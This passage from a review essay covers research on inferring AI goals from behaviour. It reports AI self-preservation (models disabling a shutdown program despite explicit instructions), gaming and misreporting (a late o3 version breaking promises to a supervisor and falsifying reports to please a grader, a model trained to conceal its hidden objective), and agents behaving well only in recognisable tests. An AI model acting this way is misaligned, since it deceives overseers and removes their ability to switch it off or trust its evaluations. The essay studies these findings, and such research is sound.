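Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B, with the goal of curing as many patients as possible. In the population it knows, 40% of patients have healthy blood pressure. Treatment A cures 40% of all patients and treatment B cures 60%, so the AI prefers B. Doctors then want to use the AI for patients who are also taking a second drug, which gives everyone healthy blood pressure. Which treatment will it choose for them?

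Bellot and colleagues construct two models that the AI might have. Both fit everything the observer has seen, but they differ on the new patients.

| | Recover with A | Recover with B |
|---|---|---|
| Original patients, both models | 40% | 60% |
| With the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

For example, 40% of patients had healthy blood pressure to begin with, so the second drug changes nothing for them. Half of them (20% of all patients) recover with A, and all of them (40%) recover with B. Nobody has seen how the other 60% would respond with healthy blood pressure, so either treatment might cure all of them or none. The AI may therefore expect A to cure anywhere from 20% to 80% of patients, and B to cure anywhere from 40% to 100%. Its preference for B over A, measured as the difference between the two rates, could be as low as 0.4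 − 0.8 = −0.4 or as high as 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

In other cases the same calculation does give an answer. Suppose 80% of patients already have healthy blood pressure, and the patients who have it and recover make up 70% of everyone given B but only 10% of everyone given A. With the second drug, B must cure at least 70% of patients. A can cure at most 30%, which is the original 10% plus all of the 20% who didn't already have healthy blood pressure. Any AI that meets the three assumptions will choose B, whatever it believes about that 20%. The more common the new situation was among the old cases, the more an observer can predict.

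Bellot and colleagues also examine what happens to the original example when the assumptions are weaker.

| What the observer assumes | Possible preference for B over A |
|---|---|
| All three assumptions | −0.4 to 0.8 |
| The AI's predictions may be off by up to 0.1 | −0.55 to 0.88 |
| The AI pursues its own idea of health, which matches at least 90% of real recoveries | −0.64 to 0.82 |
| The AI's idea of health may have nothing to do with recovery | −1 to 1 |

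In the last row, the observer doesn't know the goal, and the old behaviour gives no information about the new. The range is just as wide if the AI knows that something about the patients has changed but nobody knows how. The range narrows if the observer watches the AI in more environments, such as a trial in which experimenters control some of the relevant conditions.

An observer can't determine some of an AI's beliefs from its outputs, even in the familiar environment. Suppose that 70% of the loans an AI makes to people in one district turn out well. The AI may have a view about what that percentage would have been if the same people had come from elsewhere, and some definitions of fairness depend on this. Bellot and colleagues prove that the AI could believe any figure from 0 to 100%, no matter how it behaves. So an observer can never conclude from outputs that the AI thinks its decisions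 are unfair in this sense, or close to fair.

### Tests that the agent can recognise

A new situation can differ from the old ones simply because nobody is testing the agent any more. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, considers agents whose behaviour may depend on this. Two objectives are *normatively indistinguishable* if they lead to exactly the same results in every test that the observer runs. Santos-Grueiro proves that tests can't identify an agent's objective if:

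- the tests cover only a finite number of situations,
- the agent's behaviour may depend on cues about whether it is in a test, and
- some other possible objective would produce the same behaviour in every test but different behaviour elsewhere.

The proof is short because the third condition contains most of the conclusion. The theorem is still useful for showing what an observer has to rule out. Running more tests of the same kind won't help, however many there are. The observer needs a reason to think that the agent can't recognise the tests, or that it would act the same way if it did.

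Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with simulated agents that have to cross a grid containing deadly lava. Blue guardrails always surround the bridge in the tests but are there only half the time in ordinary use, when the lava is just as deadly. One agent always avoids the lava. Another also tries to take as few steps as possible, and uses a risky shortcut when it sees few guardrails. The table gives their failure rates over 100,000 attempts in each setting.

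| | In tests | In ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Careful agent | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Agent that takes shortcuts | 0.008% | 48.4% |

The second agent did very slightly better in the tests. It only has to respond to guardrails, so it doesn't need a concept of a test or a wish to deceive anyone. Santos-Grueiro also describes an agent that relies on the guardrails to find its way and makes mistakes without them. That agent lacks an ability, while the one that takes shortcuts has an extra goal, but an observer who saw only the tests couldn't tell either from the careful agent.

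There is a limit to how far an agent's behaviour can differ between tests and ordinary use, which depends on how well it can tell them apart. Suppose that the two are equally common, and let I be the amount of information, in nats, that the agent's observations give about which one it is in. If V is the largest possible difference between the two settings in the probability of any kind of behaviour, then

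V ≤ √(2I)

For example, if a cue appears in 60% of tests and 40% of ordinary cases, and nothing else distinguishes them, I is about 0.02 and V is at most about 0.2, so misbehaviour could be at most about 20 percentage points more common in ordinary use than in tests. The guardrails gave the agent much more information, because no test used a bridge without them.

Observers can therefore learn more by making tests resemble ordinary use. But anything the agent sees, including the task itself, could reveal that it is being tested. It is easy to disguise a test of how an AI answers letters, but people most want to know what it would do in situations like having control of a power station, and tests of those are much harder to disguise.

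Tests can find failures and show how reliably a system behaves in the situations they cover, and Santos-Grueiro doesn't conclude that testing is useless. But tests don't by themselves show why the system behaves that way or what it will do in other situations.

### Conditions under which outputs suffice

An observer has the best chance of learning a system's goal from its outputs when five conditions hold:

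1. *There are few candidate goals.* The permeable wall could decide between "go right" and "reach the wall" because the two goals predicted different moves. It couldn't have ruled out a goal that nobody had thought of.
2. *The observer knows what the agent can do and what mistakes it makes.* Without any such limits, Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem allows every goal to fit every policy. Bellot and colleagues' bounds also widen as soon as the agent's predictions may be wrong.
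3. *The observer has seen varied situations.* A few levels with the coin in a new place revealed what any number with the coin at the end could not. Environments that the observer designs, as in Amin and Singh's procedure, are better still.
4. *The agent behaves the same whether or not anyone is testing it.* Santos-Grueiro's bound guarantees this if the agent can't tell the difference. Otherwise the observer needs some other reason to believe it.
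5. *The observer only wants to predict the agent.* Two explanations that agree about everything the agent will do are equally good for this purpose, as with Aunt Bertha's replies. Someone who wants to help the agent has to choose between them.

A laboratory mouse comes close to meeting all five conditions. It probably wants food, safety or a mate, biologists know roughly what it can see and remember, and an experimenter can move the cheese as often as they like. Being in a laboratory may make the mouse nervous, but it isn't trying to influence what the experimenter thinks of it. The experimenter usually just wants to predict where it will go next.

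A job interview meets hardly any of these conditions. The applicant may want the job for dozens of reasons, the employer sees only an hour of conversation in a single room, and the applicant knows what the conversation is for. Employers partly make up for this by asking former colleagues, who saw the applicant in many situations, often when nothing was at stake. This evidence still consists only of outputs, but they are much harder to stage.

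## What has been learned about the goals of language models?

In some ways, language models are convenient to study. Researchers can copy one, run it thousands of times from the same starting point, and record everything that happens inside it, none of which they can do with a mouse. But biologists know roughly what a mouse wants, and nobody has comparable knowledge about a language model.

### Uncertain beliefs and uncertain goals

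Smith and colleagues find language models a harder case than animals because observers are often unsure of both a model's goals and its beliefs. One possible goal is to reduce *training loss*, the measure of error that training minimises. Smith and colleagues consider this too abstract, like saying that every animal's goal is to spread its genes, when animals don't think about their genes as they look for food.

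A model's apparent beliefs also depend heavily on the text it is given, and it readily treats a description of a situation as an instruction to play a part. If a researcher tells a model that it is a trader who has made an illegal deal, and the model then lies about the deal, it may be trying to deceive someone, or it may be playing a character who is trying to.

With people, we can often check words against actions. If someone says the ice is safe but walks round the pond, we doubt he believes it. In an ordinary conversation, a model only produces text, so there is no separate action to check. For this reason, Smith and colleagues suggest that models which write software or use tools may be better subjects.

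Even behaviour that looks like a trick may not involve a goal. A dog might whine at the door as if it needed to go out, and then play in the garden. It may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who is clearly sceptical, it has probably learned a habit. Researchers can test a language model in the same way, by changing one thing about its situation and checking whether its behaviour changes as the supposed goal would require.

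### Ability and effort

When a model fails at a task, it may not be pursuing the goal, or it may be unable to reach it. Measures based on success, such as maximum entropy goal-directedness, don't separate the two. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore measure how fully a model uses the abilities it has:

score = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

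In one task, the model must build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. It can measure any block as often as it likes, but each measurement is typically off by about 10%. Two blocks chosen at random have an average total height of 15 cm. Suppose a model's towers average 16 cm, but would average 17 cm if it measured as carefully as it can. Its score is (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5. A model that is bad at measuring can still score 1 if its towers are as tall as its measuring ability allows.

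To find out what each model could do, Everitt and colleagues tested the steps separately and simulated the result of combining them. They used four tasks:

- *Information gathering*: build the tallest two-block tower from noisy measurements.
- *Cognitive effort*: given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers as equal as possible.
- *Plan and execute*: do the same and build the towers, while 20% of actions go wrong at random and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia sometimes appear.
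- *Combined*: measure the blocks, plan the two towers and build them.

Eight models were tested in March and April 2025, all of them now well behind the best current models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities, but most models fell short, especially when they had to take measurements. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them.

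The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something about the model and not just the task. When the researchers told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it", it did better, but still not as well as its abilities allowed.

A low score shows that a model didn't fully pursue the goal in its instructions, but the model may have been pursuing a different goal. Everitt and colleagues mention that developers may train models to keep their answers short and finish promptly. A model with that goal would have a good reason not to measure a block ten times.

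### A key with no door

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Raghu Arghal and colleagues studied both a model's behaviour and its internal states. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to move one step at a time through a grid to a goal square. The model could see the whole grid as text. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and some were open while others were mazes.

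The model made more mistakes on larger grids and on those with more walls. But its performance did not change significantly when the researchers rotated or reflected a grid, or swapped the start and the goal. This is evidence against goals such as going to a particular corner, which would fit the behaviour of the agent that ignored cheese in Langosco and colleagues' maze.

They then added keys, and explained in the prompt what keys and doors do.

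| Grid | What the model did |
|---|---|
| A locked door blocks the way, and a key opens it | Fetched the key and reached the goal in every run |
| A key but no door | Picked up the key in 17% of runs |
| Two equally short routes, one with a useless key | Picked up the key in 67% of runs |

In the grids with a key but no door, 75% of the model's non-optimal moves went towards the key. Some of these moves would have gone that way by chance, so this figure probably overstates the key's influence. Only about 3% of all moves were non-optimal, and the model reached the goal square in 98.9% of runs. Assuming that the model wants to reach the goal square therefore predicts its behaviour on these grids very well, but not perfectly.

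Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes competed with its instructions. We could describe this as a weak second goal of collecting keys. An experimenter could test how weak it is by placing the key further and further out of the way and measuring how far the model will go to collect it.

To study the model's internal states, the researchers used *probes*, small classifiers trained to read a particular fact from a network's activations. One probe predicted what was in each square of the grid, using activations from just before the model started its written reasoning. It was right about 70–75% of the time. The resulting map put the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, but it often missed walls.

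The researchers then worked out the best moves on this map. They found that 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the map. Similarly, Dennett's mouse may walk towards the cat because it hasn't noticed it. An observer who saw only the model's behaviour might have concluded that it wasn't really trying to reach the goal, but the probe suggests that it was often mistaken about where things were.

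There are reasons to be cautious about this. On an open grid, two of the four possible moves often lead closer to the goal, so a wrong move can easily look right on an inaccurate map. The map also predicted the model's moves less well overall than the real grid did.

A second probe was used to predict the model's plans from its activations. It predicted the next move correctly 42% of the time before the model wrote out its reasoning and 66% of the time afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. It predicted all of the next five moves correctly 7% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. So the activations contained some information about later moves, although not much.

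A probe can show that information is present in a network without showing that the network uses it. Arghal and colleagues replaced the model's activations with those from a grid where the model or the goal was in a different place. This affected the model's moves only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, and only at the text describing the grid or just before the answer. Replacing them in a single layer at the points where the probes had decoded the map had no effect.

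These probes were also used to look for beliefs and plans, not desires. An observer can use them to learn roughly where the model believes the goal square is, but the observer already knew from the prompt that the model was supposed to go there.

### Pleasing the grader

Developers often train models by reinforcement learning with a *grader*, an automated process that scores their answers. A model may learn to do what its users want or to do whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what users want, both goals produce the same behaviour, as "get the coin" and "go right" did in CoinRun.

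*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which doing what the user asked conflicted with satisfying a grader. When a user asked a model for a random odd number, but a stray note in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones, the model answered "4".

Their full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, describes a more systematic test:

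1. Generate thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader prefers single quotation marks in computer code and users prefer double ones. (In the programming language they used, both work equally well.)
2. Train one copy of the model on these documents, and another on documents in which the preferences are reversed.
3. Give both copies the same programming tasks and compare how often they use single quotation marks.

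If the first copy uses them 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that serves its users would have a negative gap, and one that ignores both preferences would have a gap of zero.

Stating these preferences in the prompt would be easier, but the model might not believe them or might suspect a test. In one experiment that stated them in the prompt, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. The documents also have to give the grader and the users opposite preferences, because a model that learned only what the grader likes might assume that users like the same thing and be trying to please the users.

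Højmark and colleagues checked their method on three models they had trained, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified all three correctly. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers think its training hadn't fully overcome an existing preference for the grader. Its gap had still moved towards users, so comparisons between versions of the same model are more trustworthy than a single gap.

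They made such a comparison with four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. On average, later versions sided with the grader more. The models' choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less.

They also tested honesty by making a model promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often the model broke the promise.

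| | Believes the grader rewards finishing and leadership wants honesty | Believes the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% |
| Late version | 87% | 9% |

The left-hand column shows that after training, the model's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted. An observer who saw only the right-hand column would think that training had made the model more honest. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, gave a similar result.

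The evidence comes from a single training run, and from versions of o3 without the safety training that a released model receives. A small gap is also hard to interpret, because a model may not care what the grader wants or may have failed to recall the documents. And the method doesn't show whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or wants it for another reason, such as to avoid being modified. In the corridor example, an observer similarly couldn't tell whether the agent valued B or was just passing through.

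Evidence from inside the models supports the same conclusion. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found signs of a grader in Claude Opus 4.8's activations in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward. The suppression result is stronger evidence than a probe alone can provide, because it shows that the representation affected what the model did.

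Researchers can also hide a goal in a model and see whether other people find it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe a contest, run by Samuel Marks and colleagues, in which four teams investigated a model trained to exploit flaws in the systems that score answers and to conceal that it was doing so. Marks and colleagues reported that three teams found the hidden objective. The fourth, which could talk to the model but had no access to its internals or training data, did not. One team's failure isn't much evidence, but it is what we would expect if a model can hide its goal in conversation.

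### Choices between outcomes

Another approach is to ask a model what it prefers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and required them to answer "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders and fitted a utility function to the answers:

P(x chosen over y) = Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) )

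Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is its variance from one answer to the next, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x's average utility is 1 higher than y's and both variances are 0.5, the model chooses x 84% of the time.

This formula fitted larger models better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model preferred x to y, y to z, and z to x. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models chose the highest-utility answer more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have developed value systems of their own.

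Some of these values are disturbing. They calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. To get this figure, they fitted a curve for each country,

U(N) = a ln N + b

where N is the number of lives. If a is the same for both countries, the number of American lives equal to one Japanese life is exp((b_Japan − b_US) / a). With a = 1, the two values of b must differ by 2.3 to give an exchange rate of ten. But if a is only 0.1, so that the model hardly responds to how many people are involved, a difference of 0.23 is enough. A shocking exchange rate can therefore come from a slight preference between countries combined with near-indifference to numbers.

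The answers may also depend on how the researcher asks. Mazeika and colleagues average over the order of the options, but a question can also be reworded in many ways. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that models' answers to questions about cultural values were unstable across formats. A preference that appears in one format and disappears in another is weak evidence of a goal.

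Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether models choose an option at least as often after it is improved. For example, a model that would rather a city built a new park than a new library should choose the park at least as often if the park is made better. They wrote 100 "ladders" of seven statements, each more attractive than the last, and compared every statement with 30 fixed alternatives. A model passed a comparison if it never chose a statement higher on the ladder less often than a lower one.

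| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Coherence didn't increase steadily with model size, but it did increase when the model reasoned before answering. The test is strict, since a dip from 50% to 48% on a single rung counts as a failure. Even so, a utility function that fits a model's choices among a fixed set of outcomes can predict its choices poorly when those outcomes change slightly.

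In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked whether models' preferences affect anything besides their choices. They found, as Mazeika and colleagues had, that a utility function predicted models' choices well, and its accuracy averaged 94% across the seven models they tested. They then asked the models to write essays, grant proposals and incident reports, and to translate from Chinese, in competitions where a sponsor would fund a named outcome if the model won. A panel of other models compared the results without knowing which outcome was at stake.

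When models worked for an outcome they ranked highly, their work won 51.2% of comparisons with work done for an outcome they ranked low, which is no better than chance. The models could have tried harder, because adding an appeal to do well produced work that won 76.8% of the time. They did respond to harmful consequences. When the sponsor would fund something harmful, their work won only 40.5% of comparisons with work done for no sponsor.

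The stated preferences may still be meaningful. A human translator may prefer one charity to another and translate equally well for both. In three of the four sets of outcomes, even the low-ranked outcomes involved saving lives. Zhou and Ackerman also mention earlier work in which models gave advice about donations that matched their preferences. But an observer can't use these rankings to predict how hard a model will work.

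People's choices often differ from the principles they state. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) looked for the same difference in three language models by comparing their stated principles with their choices in detailed scenarios. One model, Claude, stayed so neutral when asked about principles that the researchers had nothing to compare its choices with.

### Resisting shutdown

In 2025, Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that their computer was about to shut down. Some models, including o3, disabled the shutdown program and went on working. Many people saw this as self-preservation.

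Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind examined the experiment in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). The models had conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning described the shutdown as an obstacle to completing its task. When the researchers stated clearly that allowing the shutdown took priority, both Gemini and o3 stopped interfering with it.

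The original behaviour was consistent with two goals, staying on and finishing the work, which predict different responses to the new instruction. A model whose main goal was to stay on would have had no reason to change its behaviour. The model may still have a weaker goal of staying on that clear instructions override, but the result can be explained without one.

Palisade's researchers later tested 13 models in *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* (2026). They confirmed that the clarity of the instructions mattered, but some models still interfered with shutdown in up to 97% of runs after being explicitly told not to, so ambiguous instructions can't explain every case. As the title suggests, these models may resist shutdown only as a means of finishing the task, though that is still a problem for an operator who can't switch the system off.

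### Do language models have goals at all?

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman's *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025) approaches this question through *interpretationism*, the view that a system has whatever beliefs and desires best make sense of its behaviour. Dennett, Davidson and Lewis held versions of it. On this view, being a neural network trained on text doesn't by itself prevent a language model from wanting something.

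Interpretationism also lets an observer tell strong attributions from weak ones by how much behaviour they explain. A desire to reach the goal square explains most of GPT-OSS-20B's moves, including those on rotated grids. A preference for saving lives in one country over another explains a model's answers to forced choices, but apparently not how hard it works.

It is less clear *what* has the goal. If a user asks a model to play a villain, the villain may want revenge, but the same network may be helping someone else with homework in another conversation. Murray Shanahan and colleagues propose thinking of a language model as playing characters, none of which is its true self. An interpretationist must then choose whether to interpret the network, a single conversation or the character, each of which may have different goals. This is an example of the boundary problem that Abel and colleagues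 describe.

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), David Chalmers argues that researchers who study the internals of AI systems should try to explain these systems in terms of attitudes to propositions, such as believing that a door is locked or wanting it to be open. He challenges them to build a *thought logging* tool that records all of a system's relevant beliefs, desires and other such attitudes over time.

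The map that Arghal and colleagues decoded is a small step in this direction, since it records something like beliefs about a grid. A full log would also have to record desires, and someone would have to decide which internal states count as desires. The same difficulty arose with Armstrong and Mindermann's poker player, Alice, because an observer could learn her goal from a number in her head only if they knew what the number meant.

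Other researchers think people attribute goals to language models too readily. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, call one cause *linguistic pareidolia*. Seeing faces in clouds is an example of pareidolia. In the linguistic version, people perceive a mind behind text that resembles human writing. Users of ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, did this too, and knowing that the speaker is a program may not prevent it.

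Freire and colleagues accept "as-if" descriptions of a model's goals. They use the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues, with some independence, goals that people have specified. They want separate evidence for each stronger claim, such as that the system understands or intends something.

Rajcic and Søgaard are more sceptical about measuring goals. They think whether a language model has the goal of blocking its engineers' access to its server is as negotiable as whether a mouse wants cheese. But they acknowledge that Everitt and colleagues' method could in theory handle some of their awkward examples, such as a stone that "wants" cheese, because the method accounts for what the system can do.

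Højmark and colleagues found that the late version of o3 broke its promise far more often when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task. Anthropomorphism is a poor explanation of their results, though it may well explain why people think a chatbot is lonely when it writes that it is. Counting quotation marks or broken promises doesn't require anyone to sense a mind in the text. Searle could accept this and still say that the model only behaves *as if* it wanted the grader's approval, like a lawn that is "thirsty" for water.
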